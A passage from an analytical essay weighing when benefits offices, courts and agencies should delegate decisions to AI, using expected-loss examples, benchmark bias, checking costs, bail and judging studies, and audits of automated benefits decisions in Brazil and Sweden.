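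At a price of 0.50, she would expect to gain nothing by deciding for herself, while the agent would buy only when rain was coming, for an expected gain of 0.25. Delegating helps at any price between 0.40 and 0.60, and outside that range the agent does what she would have done anyway, so she should delegate whatever the price. Yet they would still disagree at a price of 0.90. If she heard the agent put the chance of rain at 60%, she would want to buy and the agent would refuse.

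She would do even better to hear the agent's estimate and then decide for herself. But a benefits office would then have to pay a caseworker to consider every claim, which is the expense that delegation was supposed to avoid.

These results assume that the principal and the agent are ideal Bayesians, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and always choose the action with the highest expected value by their own standards. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, especially for neural networks, whose preferences can be inconsistent or change with the context. They seem right to argue that universal delegation can't be easier with opaque agents if it requires near-perfect agreement even between ideal agents who understand each other. The more permissive result about single kinds of decision is less secure, because an erratic system's behaviour doesn't follow from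 any fixed set of beliefs and values. An office can still measure how often such a system is wrong about the claims it will handle, and use that rate in the expected-loss comparison.

### Why a benchmark average can be too flattering

If the office takes the error rate from a benchmark instead, the comparison can be wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies systems that do one task very well but fail at another that looks much the same. Gans compares such a system to a bridge, where the pylons are tasks it has learned and the spans are the gaps between them. In a gap, the system has to infer an answer from the nearest tasks it has learned, and the answer is less reliable when the gap is wider.

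Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe and relies on the engineer's figure, she will be wrongly reassured. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

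A benchmark with one question for each gap is like the engineer's average, while users are like the walker. In Gans's model, users meet 1 + CV² times the benchmark's error, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the factor is 1.36. In his main version, where the system's knowledge is scattered at random, CV is 1 and users meet twice the benchmark's error. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span but leave the factor unchanged. This may partly explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve.

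The effect could reverse the office's decision. Say the AI gets 4% of claims wrong when the claimant's pay is steady and 20% wrong when it is irregular. A test with equal numbers of both gives the 12% error rate used above. If 80% of the claims the office receives involve irregular pay, the true error rate is 16.8%. At £1,000 per error, the expected loss is £173 instead of £125, and the caseworkers, at £150, are the better choice.

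The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If 80% of the claimants have steady wages, the AI gets only 7.2% of claims wrong and its expected loss is £77. Gans finds a bias in only one direction because he assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over all possible tasks, so most fall in the large gaps. That assumption may not fit an office with mostly routine claims. His model doesn't show how uneven any real system is, and he notes that standard leaderboards usually don't either, so the office needs to test the AI on a fair sample of its own claims.

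If the office can tell which claims the AI handles badly, it can delegate only the others. Where 80% of claims involve irregular pay, it could give those to caseworkers at £150 each and let the AI decide the rest at £45. The average would be £129, lower than if either the AI or the caseworkers decided every claim. This assumes that caseworkers are equally accurate on both kinds of claim. Gans shows that users who can see where a system is reliable can benefit from it even if relying on it everywhere would do harm. But something in the file has to mark the unreliable cases, so this wouldn't help with an erratic system.

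### Why workers may delegate too much

Often the caseworker, not the office, decides whether to use the AI for a claim. In Gans's model, a worker considers both what delegation is worth to the organisation and how much effort it saves him. Suppose the AI's errors cost £1,500 each, so that using it costs the office £35 more per claim than having the caseworker decide. A caseworker who would pay £40 to avoid working through the file will still use the AI, because his own saving is larger than the office's loss, even when he counts that loss in full.

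A caseworker who cared less about the office's losses would delegate even more, although Gans leaves this out of the model. Benchmarks make the problem worse because managers may approve or even require a tool based on an average that is too optimistic for their staff's work. According to Gans, workers under pressure may then use the tool for doubtful cases. When the mistakes come to light, people can lose trust in the tool and restrict it to tasks they consider safe.

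They may then use the AI too little. Someone who never gives it a certain kind of task won't notice when a newer version can do that task. An office can't learn from the model which of these mistakes its staff are making, but the model does give a reason to decide centrally which claims the AI may handle.

### What checking costs

An office can reduce the harm from errors by having someone check the AI's decisions, but the checks cost money and will miss some mistakes. Take again the AI whose errors cost £1,500 each. Suppose a check costs £20 per claim and catches 60% of the errors, and that a caseworker then decides the affected claims correctly at £50 each. The expected loss is

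5 + 20 + 0.12 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 1,500) ≈ £101.

Without checks, this AI did worse than the caseworkers, at £185 against their £150. With checks, it does comfortably better than they do. But if the checks caught fewer than about 32% of the errors, the office would do better to leave the decisions to its caseworkers.

With the other figures fixed, the best arrangement depends on how often the AI is wrong:

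| AI error rate | Arrangement with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 2.3% | The AI decides without checks |
| 2.3% to 19.8% | The AI decides and someone checks |
| Above 19.8% | Caseworkers decide |

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds the same three arrangements in a more general model, in which a worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking. The arrangement can switch abruptly with small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI, and this doesn't depend on the exact formula for the costs.

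Such a switch can increase wrong decisions even when the AI has improved. At an AI error rate of 2.4%, the office checks every claim, and just under 1% of claims end in an uncorrected error. If the rate falls to 2.2%, the office stops checking, and 2.2% of claims end in an uncorrected error, more than twice as many. The expected loss still falls, because the office saves £20 per claim by not checking.

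Checking helps most when the AI is about as good as the alternative. At an error rate of 9.7%, the unchecked AI and the caseworkers both have an expected loss of £150, and checking reduces that loss by about £64. Gans similarly concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use without review.

Some tasks are also much harder to check than others. An official can easily confirm that an AI has added up three months' wages correctly, but not that it was right to judge that two flatmates are living as a couple. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose breaking a task into parts until each part can be checked, and delegating it only then. An office that followed this advice might let the AI calculate incomes while officials decided who was in a couple. The researchers also point out that monitoring an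 AI closely enough for a high-stakes task may cost more than having a person do it. For a trivial task, agreeing terms and verifying the result can cost more than the task is worth.

### What the comparison leaves out

Expected loss adds up everyone's losses, regardless of who bears them. In the first example, the AI reduces the total from £150 to £125 per claim. The office's own costs fall from £50 to £5, but the cost of errors, which claimants and taxpayers bear, rises from £100 to £120. The office could compensate them out of its savings, but the AI has the lower expected loss even if it doesn't.

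A pound also matters more to a tenant who is about to be evicted than to a ministry. If we allow for this by counting losses outside the office more than 2.25 times as heavily as the office's own costs, the caseworkers become the better choice. People may reasonably disagree about the right weight, and the office that saves the money is not a neutral judge of it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that in markets for AI agents, safety could become a luxury good if only wealthier users can afford well-checked work. They suggest guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of reliability.

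The comparison also allows smaller losses elsewhere to outweigh a wrongful refusal. If claimants have a right to be given reasons, or to have a person decide, the office may have to respect that right even when doing so raises the expected loss.

Some losses are too rare or too unfamiliar to estimate. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces a decision repeatedly could try both delegating and not delegating, and gradually favour whichever works better. They add that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. Suppose the AI has a small chance of releasing confidential files, which would cause £1 million of harm. Its £25 advantage per claim would disappear if this happened as often as once in 40,000 claims. A trial of 5,000 claims without an incident would not rule out a much higher rate. A system that released files once in every 1,700 claims would still have about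 a 5% chance of passing, and its expected loss would be over £700 per claim instead of £125. The office can avoid guessing the probability by giving the AI no access to those files, though it may then lose some of the reach that made delegation attractive.

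## The case for: AI may err less than the people it replaces

An expected-loss comparison needs two error rates, one for the AI system and one for the people who would otherwise decide. Many defenders of delegation think the human rate is higher than most of us assume. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution should compare an AI system with the best available alternative, not with perfection.
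2. The people who make these decisions now are often wrong.
3. For some decisions, an AI system is wrong less often.
4. For those decisions, refusing to delegate therefore causes harm that the institution could avoid.

The argument can hold even if AI systems are inconsistent and overconfident, since officials may be more so. But it requires that the AI's errors do no more harm on average than the officials' errors, and it supports extensive delegation only if AI makes a large share of all decisions better than they do.

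### What counts as the best available alternative

In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that governments already run on human algorithms, meaning the workings of officials' brains and the procedures of agencies and courts. Officials forget things, get tired and hold prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai want governments to compare human and digital algorithms case by case, and to adopt AI only where it demonstrably improves on current practice.

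Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, makes a similar case in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2024), emphasising that algorithms can avoid bias and random inconsistency. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the article at length, and the blogger adds that he would prefer an algorithm to decide bail for someone he loved if he didn't know who the judge would be. Sunstein also observes that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. This double standard works against people who want correct decisions, because it leads them to keep the worse decision-maker.

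It is hard to object to comparing AI with real officials, since no benefits office can hire an ideal one. But defenders of AI sometimes make the comparison too narrow by considering only the office's current caseworkers. The office could also train them better, simplify the rules, or use a formula that a clerk can work out by hand. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that well-designed formulas of this kind are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. If so, an AI system that makes fewer errors than the caseworkers may still not be the best option, because a claimant can check a short formula much more easily.

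### Clinical and statistical prediction

Evidence that formulas can outperform experts is older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula or table combines it. He found about twenty studies that tested both methods on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend, and in nearly all of them the statistical method did at least as well.

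William Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies in a meta-analysis. On average, statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Sunstein reports that in the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. He calls the improvement slight, but it can matter when an institution makes many decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the formula would make 2,700 errors and the clinicians 3,200. The 500 additional errors are the avoidable harm in the argument's conclusion. Even with the formula, 2,700 people would still be wronged, which is a reason to want an appeal process whichever method the institution uses.

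Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Sunstein describes, 160 teams used data on thousands of families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict how the families would be doing when the child was 15. No team predicted well, and for events such as whether the main caregiver had lost a job, the algorithms were only slightly better than chance. The challenge didn't test social workers, who may do no better. But when nobody can predict an outcome, the best alternative may be to decide in a way that doesn't depend on predicting it.

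A commercial product can also perform worse than the research on formulas suggests. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS uses over 130 variables, yet it predicted no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In a later experiment by Lin and colleagues (2020), however, people did about as well as the algorithm only when they learned after each case whether they had been right. They did worse without that feedback, and judges rarely get it so promptly.

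### The New York bail study

The best-known test on real government decisions concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, which gives researchers a definite outcome to predict. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, training a machine-learning model on some cases and testing it on others.

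The model and the judges disagreed sharply about some defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and the results suggested that judges were influenced by "noise", meaning details that are weak predictors of risk.

Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, so this doesn't show that the model would have done better overall. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) names this difficulty, which arises because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. Suppose 100 young men have identical records, and a judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to the hearing. Six of them miss court. A model without data on the relatives will put the risk at 10% for all 100. If 16 of the 40 jailed men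 would also have missed court, the true risk for the whole group is 22%, and releasing them all would lead to more missed court dates than the model predicts.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss court. The researchers can have the model pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 50 of those 100 had missed court, 85 failures remain among 800 releases, compared with the strict judge's 104. The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them.

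This method can test the model's choices about whom else to jail, but not a decision to release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. To estimate the effect of replacing judges altogether, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. In their simulations, these gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities in jailing. They got similar results with national data.

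These large gains come from a simulation, and other research on bail gives a reason to doubt its underlying assumption. Sunstein cites work in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed the algorithms, apparently because those judges used information the algorithms lacked. If judges notice things that never enter the record, the people they jail may be riskier than those they release with the same record.

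In a more recent comparison, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of a risk score in Wisconsin. They counted it as an error to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or to release without bail someone who would not. By this standard, the risk score or a large language model deciding alone would have done worse than the judge. In a commentary on this work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) stresses that evaluators still have to rely on data from the system they hope to improve.

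The two results are compatible. The Wisconsin score is a simple points system designed for use in many places, whereas Kleinberg's group trained a more flexible model on New York's own defendants. Together they show that a court would need to know how well a particular system predicts for that court's own defendants, because "AI predicts better than judges" is too general a claim to act on.

### Language models against judges

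A bail court can find out later whether a released defendant returned to court. Most legal decisions have no outcome that can be checked this way, so researchers who compare language models with judges have to decide for themselves which answers are right.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. In the original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the judges decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The study varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The judges' rates of upholding the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors had predicted that it would matter more. GPT-4o followed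 precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Changing its instructions did not make it behave more like a judge.

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters* (2024). The judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident with connections to both states. Some had to use a fairly strict rule, which picks the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a looser standard, which picks the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. Many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

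GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner said that the human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models made none.

This supports the claim that AI errs less only if a departure from the researchers' reading of the law is an error. Posner and Saran adopt that definition from the earlier experiment but acknowledge that a loose standard gives judges discretion, so some of the "errors" may be legitimate judgments. Klerman and Spamann also found no sympathy effect among their 61 judges, so the large sympathy effect in the first experiment may be specific to that case or to its small sample.

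Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more closely makes the model a better or worse judge. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, yet few people would want them as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. In the war crimes experiment, for example, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

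Rigid accuracy would, however, improve many administrative decisions. The warehouse worker with the double payment needs someone to apply the three-month average correctly, and a system that always did so would help her. It would be less help to a claimant who missed the deadline by a day because she was in hospital, if the rules made no exception. A caseworker might accept her form anyway. Whether that is an error or good administration depends on how much discretion the office wants its staff to have.

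Both experiments also gave the models an easier task than deciding a real case. The researchers supplied the facts, so nobody had to decide which witness was lying or notice that a document was missing. GPT-5's perfect score on variations of one accident is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on hundreds of different disputes would be. Klerman and Spamann had made their experiment public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have learned about it in training.

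A model may also lack the authority to interpret rules, even if it always agrees with judges. The Chicago account mentions a federal appellate judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although it didn't decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects that any computer can put words on a page, and that supporters have no plausible account of what would make those words a legitimate legal interpretation. The objection is weaker when the rule leaves nothing to interpret, as with an average of three monthly wages.

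### When a good prediction leads to a bad decision

Wang and colleagues criticize what they call predictive optimization, in which a machine-learning system predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about her. This would include predicting whether the warehouse worker will commit fraud next year, but not checking her income against the existing rule. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they examined eight systems closely and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one. They conclude that institutions should regard such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws.

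One of these flaws is that predicting an outcome doesn't show what to do about it. Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) had argued that for many policy problems a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem of this sort. A defendant who is likely to miss court might come if the court sent him a text message or paid his bus fare, but his risk score doesn't show which of these would work, or whether jail is necessary. The decision can also change the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

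A defender can answer that judges face the same problem. They too predict what a defendant will do, and they usually know little about what jail will do to him. If the law allows only release or jail, a court that predicts better can jail the same number of people and have fewer released defendants miss court. This seems right within those limits, but buying a better prediction tool may distract the court from asking for better options. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating automated systems as interventions, by tracing how a prediction affects officials' decisions and then people's lives. Passing this test would be much stronger evidence that a system reduces harm than predicting well alone.

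The system may also predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro, which helped choose patients for extra care, was supposed to identify those with the greatest medical needs but predicted their healthcare costs instead. Patients with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little, so choosing patients by cost would miss some of the people who most needed help, even if the predictions were accurate. Developers can sometimes find a better measure, but it has to be in the data already, and much of what institutions care about, such as a child's safety at home, is hard to record.

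How people label the training data can cause a similar problem. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) compares asking people whether an item has certain factual features with asking them whether it breaks a rule. People who only reported the features identified more apparent violations than people who judged whether the rule had been broken. A model trained on factual labels could therefore be harsher than human judges while still scoring very well against its labels.

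Systems often do worse in use than in development. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, using 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Epic, a healthcare technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the probability that the tool rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. An independent study in 2021 found a score of 0.63.

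Testing a system on local cases before using it answers the objection in principle, but hundreds of hospitals had already used the sepsis tool by the time the poor results came out. Officials also make mistakes when they move to an unfamiliar place, though an official who sees that violent crime is rare there can adjust without retraining.

People may also change their behaviour once they know what a system predicts. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by the years of life a transplant would add. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. This objection is less specific to AI than the others, because ordinary rules create such incentives too. For example, an income limit for housing benefit can discourage a tenant from working an extra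 shift.

Wang and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that nobody required caseworkers or judges to pass a comparable test, and that delay also harms people if the AI really is better. But an institution that hasn't compared the AI with its staff on its own cases doesn't know whether delegating or waiting would cause the avoidable harm.

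### Choices with no right answer

The argument from error rates assumes that each decision has a right answer. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that an important group of decisions has none. Suppose a council has one vacant flat and two families who need it. The first family lives in worse conditions, but the second would benefit more from the move because their daughter has regular treatment at a hospital near the flat. After considering everything relevant, the council may conclude that neither family has the better claim.

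Suppose the council learns that the flat is also slightly closer to the daughter's school. The second family's claim is now a little stronger than it was, but this hardly settles the matter. If the claims had been exactly equal, so that the council could toss a coin, any small improvement would have settled it. Chang thinks such options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either.

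According to Kozlovski, data can't help with a choice like this, because there is nothing to discover. The council has to commit to a value, such as putting the worst-off first, and that commitment gives it a reason to choose that it didn't have before. He accepts that an algorithm could easily produce an answer, but objects that people who let it do so give up the power to decide what kind of person or society they want to be.

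Some philosophers doubt that options are ever on a par. They say that either the comparison is vague or one option is better and we can't tell which. A well-informed AI system might help in the second case. But the council has no obvious way to tell whether its choice is of that kind, so it would be rash to assume that every hard choice has a right answer that a better model will find.

Even if Chang is right, a council could make the commitment once, after a public debate, and let an AI system apply it to each vacant flat. This might respect the council's values better than leaving the choice to whichever housing officer is on duty, who would be committing the whole town to her own priorities. Kozlovski's argument is therefore strongest against letting AI write the rules or choose between values that the rules leave open. But rules rarely anticipate every case, so some hard choices will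 remain. Posner would keep people for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the AI or the officer for these hard choices, though cost or speed might.

### Where the argument holds

The case is most convincing when a clear rule or a later event shows what the right answer was, and the institution can compare the AI with its staff on a fair sample of its own cases. Examples include calculating average income, spotting duplicate claims and checking whether an application is complete. An office can have experienced staff decide a few hundred such cases very carefully, then see how often the AI and the ordinary caseworkers get them wrong.

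Some predictions also qualify, especially when acting on them takes little effort and reveals whether they were right. A city that uses AI to choose which restaurants to inspect learns from each inspection whether the kitchen was dirty. It can avoid the selective-labels problem by inspecting a few restaurants at random, whereas randomizing decisions about jail would be much harder to justify. *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) describes a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and warns the call-taker of a possible cardiac arrest. The system raises many false alarms and misses some real cases, but the service detects more cardiac arrests with it than without it, while sending a few extra ambulances. Rejecting the system because it is imperfect would lead to patient deaths.

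Bolander also offers a rule of thumb that AI does better on more clearly defined problems. Language models have since become good at loosely defined tasks such as conversation, which he expected to remain extremely hard. A clear definition still matters for delegation, because without one an institution can't tell whether the AI makes fewer errors than its staff.

Delegating bail decisions is harder to justify. A model trained on local data may well predict missed court dates better than the average judge, but the evidence for replacing judges depends on assumptions about what the people they jailed would have done if released. Predicting that someone will miss court also doesn't show that jail is the right response. In decisions such as whether to take a child from her parents, the outcome is hard to measure and the intervention can do great harm, so a low error rate on a recorded proxy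 for that outcome would do very little to justify delegation.

This may still leave a large number of decisions, because much of what a benefits office does is routine.

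## The case for: shorter delays, lower cost and uniform treatment

An AI system that makes more mistakes than caseworkers may still do less harm overall, because delays also harm people. A tenant who qualifies for housing benefit but waits six months for a decision goes without the money for as long as one whom the office wrongly refuses and then pays on appeal six months later. When a safety agency never inspects a dangerous lorry, other road users bear the risk. Ordinary error rates leave out both harms because they cover only the decisions an institution has made.

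Supporters of delegation argue that even if AI is no more accurate than officials, it can decide faster and more cheaply, and can reach cases that officials never get to. They add that a single system would treat similar people alike, which different officials often fail to do.

### What a backlog costs

Suppose 60,000 housing benefit claims are waiting and caseworkers decide 5,000 a month. Clearing the backlog takes a year, so the average wait is six months. The office eventually pays arrears, but each month of waiting still costs a claimant £100, for example in interest on debts. The delay therefore costs an average of £600 per claim, or £36 million in all.

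An AI system could decide all the claims at once but would get 5 percentage points more of them wrong. The AI is better as long as these extra errors cost less than an average of £600 per claim, which means that each error must cost less than £12,000 (£600 ÷ 0.05). At £1,000 per error, the figure used in the earlier comparison, the extra errors would cost £50 per claim. If the AI also saves £45 on each decision, the break-even point rises to £12,900 per error.

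Some errors could cost more than that. A tenant who is wrongly refused £400 a month and never appeals loses £14,400 in three years. But the average error would have to cost nearly this much to reverse the result, so faster decisions can outweigh a considerable loss of accuracy.

However, if 5,000 new claims arrive each month, the caseworkers can keep up with them once the backlog is gone. The office could therefore use the AI to clear the backlog and then return the work to its staff. Delay justifies permanent delegation only if claims keep arriving faster than people can decide them.

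New claims may well increase, partly because of AI. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia's government, wants AI agents to handle routine transactions in minutes. But *The Agentic State*, ChinaTalk's interview with him, also discusses how AI makes it easier to file permit and grant applications and requests for information, and how these could overwhelm governments. If new claims rose by a fifth, to 6,000 a month, the backlog in the example would grow by 12,000 a year.

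### Cases that nobody examines

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates commercial lorries and buses for the US Transportation Department, handles about 500,000 inspections a year. There are around 7 million drivers, so those inspections reach at most about 7% of them. The agency expects that many fraudulent carriers escape. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several of the department's units, said in May 2026 that "transformative" uses would require people to get out of the loop, giving up control over whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. Otherwise, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

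Wider coverage can make up for poor accuracy. Suppose inspectors check 7% of drivers at random and find 90% of the violations among them. They would find about 6% of all violations. An AI system that found only 30% of violations but checked everyone would find almost five times as many. The gap would be smaller in practice because real inspectors choose suspicious cases. But if the system also wrongly flagged 1% of the 7 million drivers, it would flag 70,000 people. They might each lose an hour if a flag led to a request for documents, but they would lose their wages if it led to an automatic suspension.

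Saini's plan is more modest than his remark about the loop suggests. The agents would start with low-risk tasks such as requesting documents, and he accepted that the government has to explain its decisions. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) also committed to "human-centered AI" in its July policy.

Other officials at the same event disagreed with Saini. Melody Bell, who runs a business centre at the Department of Energy, said that her organisation would never take people out of the process. Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, said that her agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. FedScoop also reports that officials from the FBI and from Immigration and Customs Enforcement have been hesitant about AI agents. Complexity is a good reason to keep people on difficult cases, but Saini was worried about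 simple checks that nobody has time to make.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), said in October that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework and monitored them continuously. He also called for regulation. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured human control. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible. The USDA's official position is that human judgment and oversight remain essential in all its uses of AI.

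### Hiring staff and simplifying the rules

The government largely caused the shortage that Rojas described. Hanrahan's *20,000 Employees Left USDA in First Half of 2025* reports that more than 20,300 people, about a fifth of the department's staff, left in the first five months of President Trump's second administration. About three-quarters of them took a financial offer that the administration had made to shrink the workforce. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* describes an office that now misses steps in verifying farmers' practices, which delays contracts and payments. If a government cuts its staff and then compares AI with those who remain, AI will look better than it would have before the cuts.

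Human staff can also extend an agency's reach if there are enough of them. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation mobilised more than 300 investigators to audit about 1,500 driver-training providers, or roughly five per investigator.

In the housing benefit example, the comparison changes if the office has other ways to speed up. For example, it might be able to double its staff, or simplify the rules so that its current staff could decide 8,000 claims a month instead of 5,000.

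| Alternative to the AI | Claims decided per month | Average wait | Cost of waiting per claim | The AI is better if an extra error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff and rules | 5,000 | 6 months | £600 | £12,000 |
| Simpler rules | 8,000 | 3.75 months | £375 | £7,500 |
| Twice the staff | 10,000 | 3 months | £300 | £6,000 |
| Both | 16,000 | under 2 months | about £188 | £3,750 |

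The table leaves out the cost of recruiting staff and the months it takes to train them, and including either would favour the AI. Even so, an AI that is easily good enough to replace the present office, with its queue, may not be good enough to replace a better-run one.

Simplifying the rules is often hard. Jen Pahlka, who founded a fund for reforming American government, discusses New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance regulations in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*. She thinks AI could help governments simplify such rules but can't supply the political will to change them, because nearly every dysfunctional policy benefits someone. Simpler rules can also be worse. For example, a monthly income limit would be worse for the warehouse worker with the double payment.

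The office could instead let the AI grant claims but never refuse them. If it granted 36,000 of the 60,000 claims immediately, caseworkers could decide the other 24,000 in under five months, and the average cost of waiting would fall from £600 to £96 per claim. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but nobody would lose a benefit because of an automatic refusal.

### Speed and errors in Brazil and Sweden

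Brazil's social security agency, the INSS, has automated many decisions, partly to shorten its queue. O Popular reported that the share of claims the agency analysed automatically rose from 10% in 2021 to 23% in 2023, when 1.794 million people were waiting. The newspaper also reported that one claim was refused in six minutes. The agency aimed to decide 55% of completed claims automatically by the end of 2025.

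The country's federal audit court checked samples of refused claims and found faults in 13.20% of the refusals staff made in 2023 and 10.94% of automatic refusals from January to May 2024 (Correio da Manhã, 2025). On these figures, the automatic system was faster and slightly more accurate.

That result warrants caution because the two samples come from different periods and the system may have handled simpler claims than the staff did. According to Anota Manaus, the court also found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal in a further 28.64% of the automatic cases. If only 8% of these doubtful cases were wrong, the automatic error rate would exceed 13.20%, although the staff's refusals may have included doubtful cases too.

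An automatic system can also have a lower error rate per refusal and still wrongly refuse more people, because it refuses more claims. Brazil's comptroller general, the CGU, linked the introduction of automatic analysis to a rise in the share of claims refused. If staff refused 400 of every 1,000 claims and an automatic system refused 500, then at the audit court's error rates the staff would wrongly refuse about 53 people and the system about 55.

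Automation did not solve the delays either. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (June 2026) reported that the audit court had found that the programme only partly met its aims, including shorter queues.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient and had usually improved legal certainty. It also found that the agencies did too little to monitor the results, and that some errors could have serious consequences for individuals.

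A later audit, the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions lead to benefits being set* (2026), covers the income figure that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency uses to set sickness and parental benefits. According to the audit, the agency makes about nine million such decisions a year and normally gets the income right, but out-of-date information leads it to set benefits too low in around 40,000 cases a year. That is about 0.4% of decisions, if each case involves one decision. The figure covers all the agency's decisions, so it isn't an error rate for automation. Faster decisions wouldn't prevent these errors, because a caseworker and a computer will both get the answer wrong if the recorded income is a year old.

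### When the outcome depends on the official

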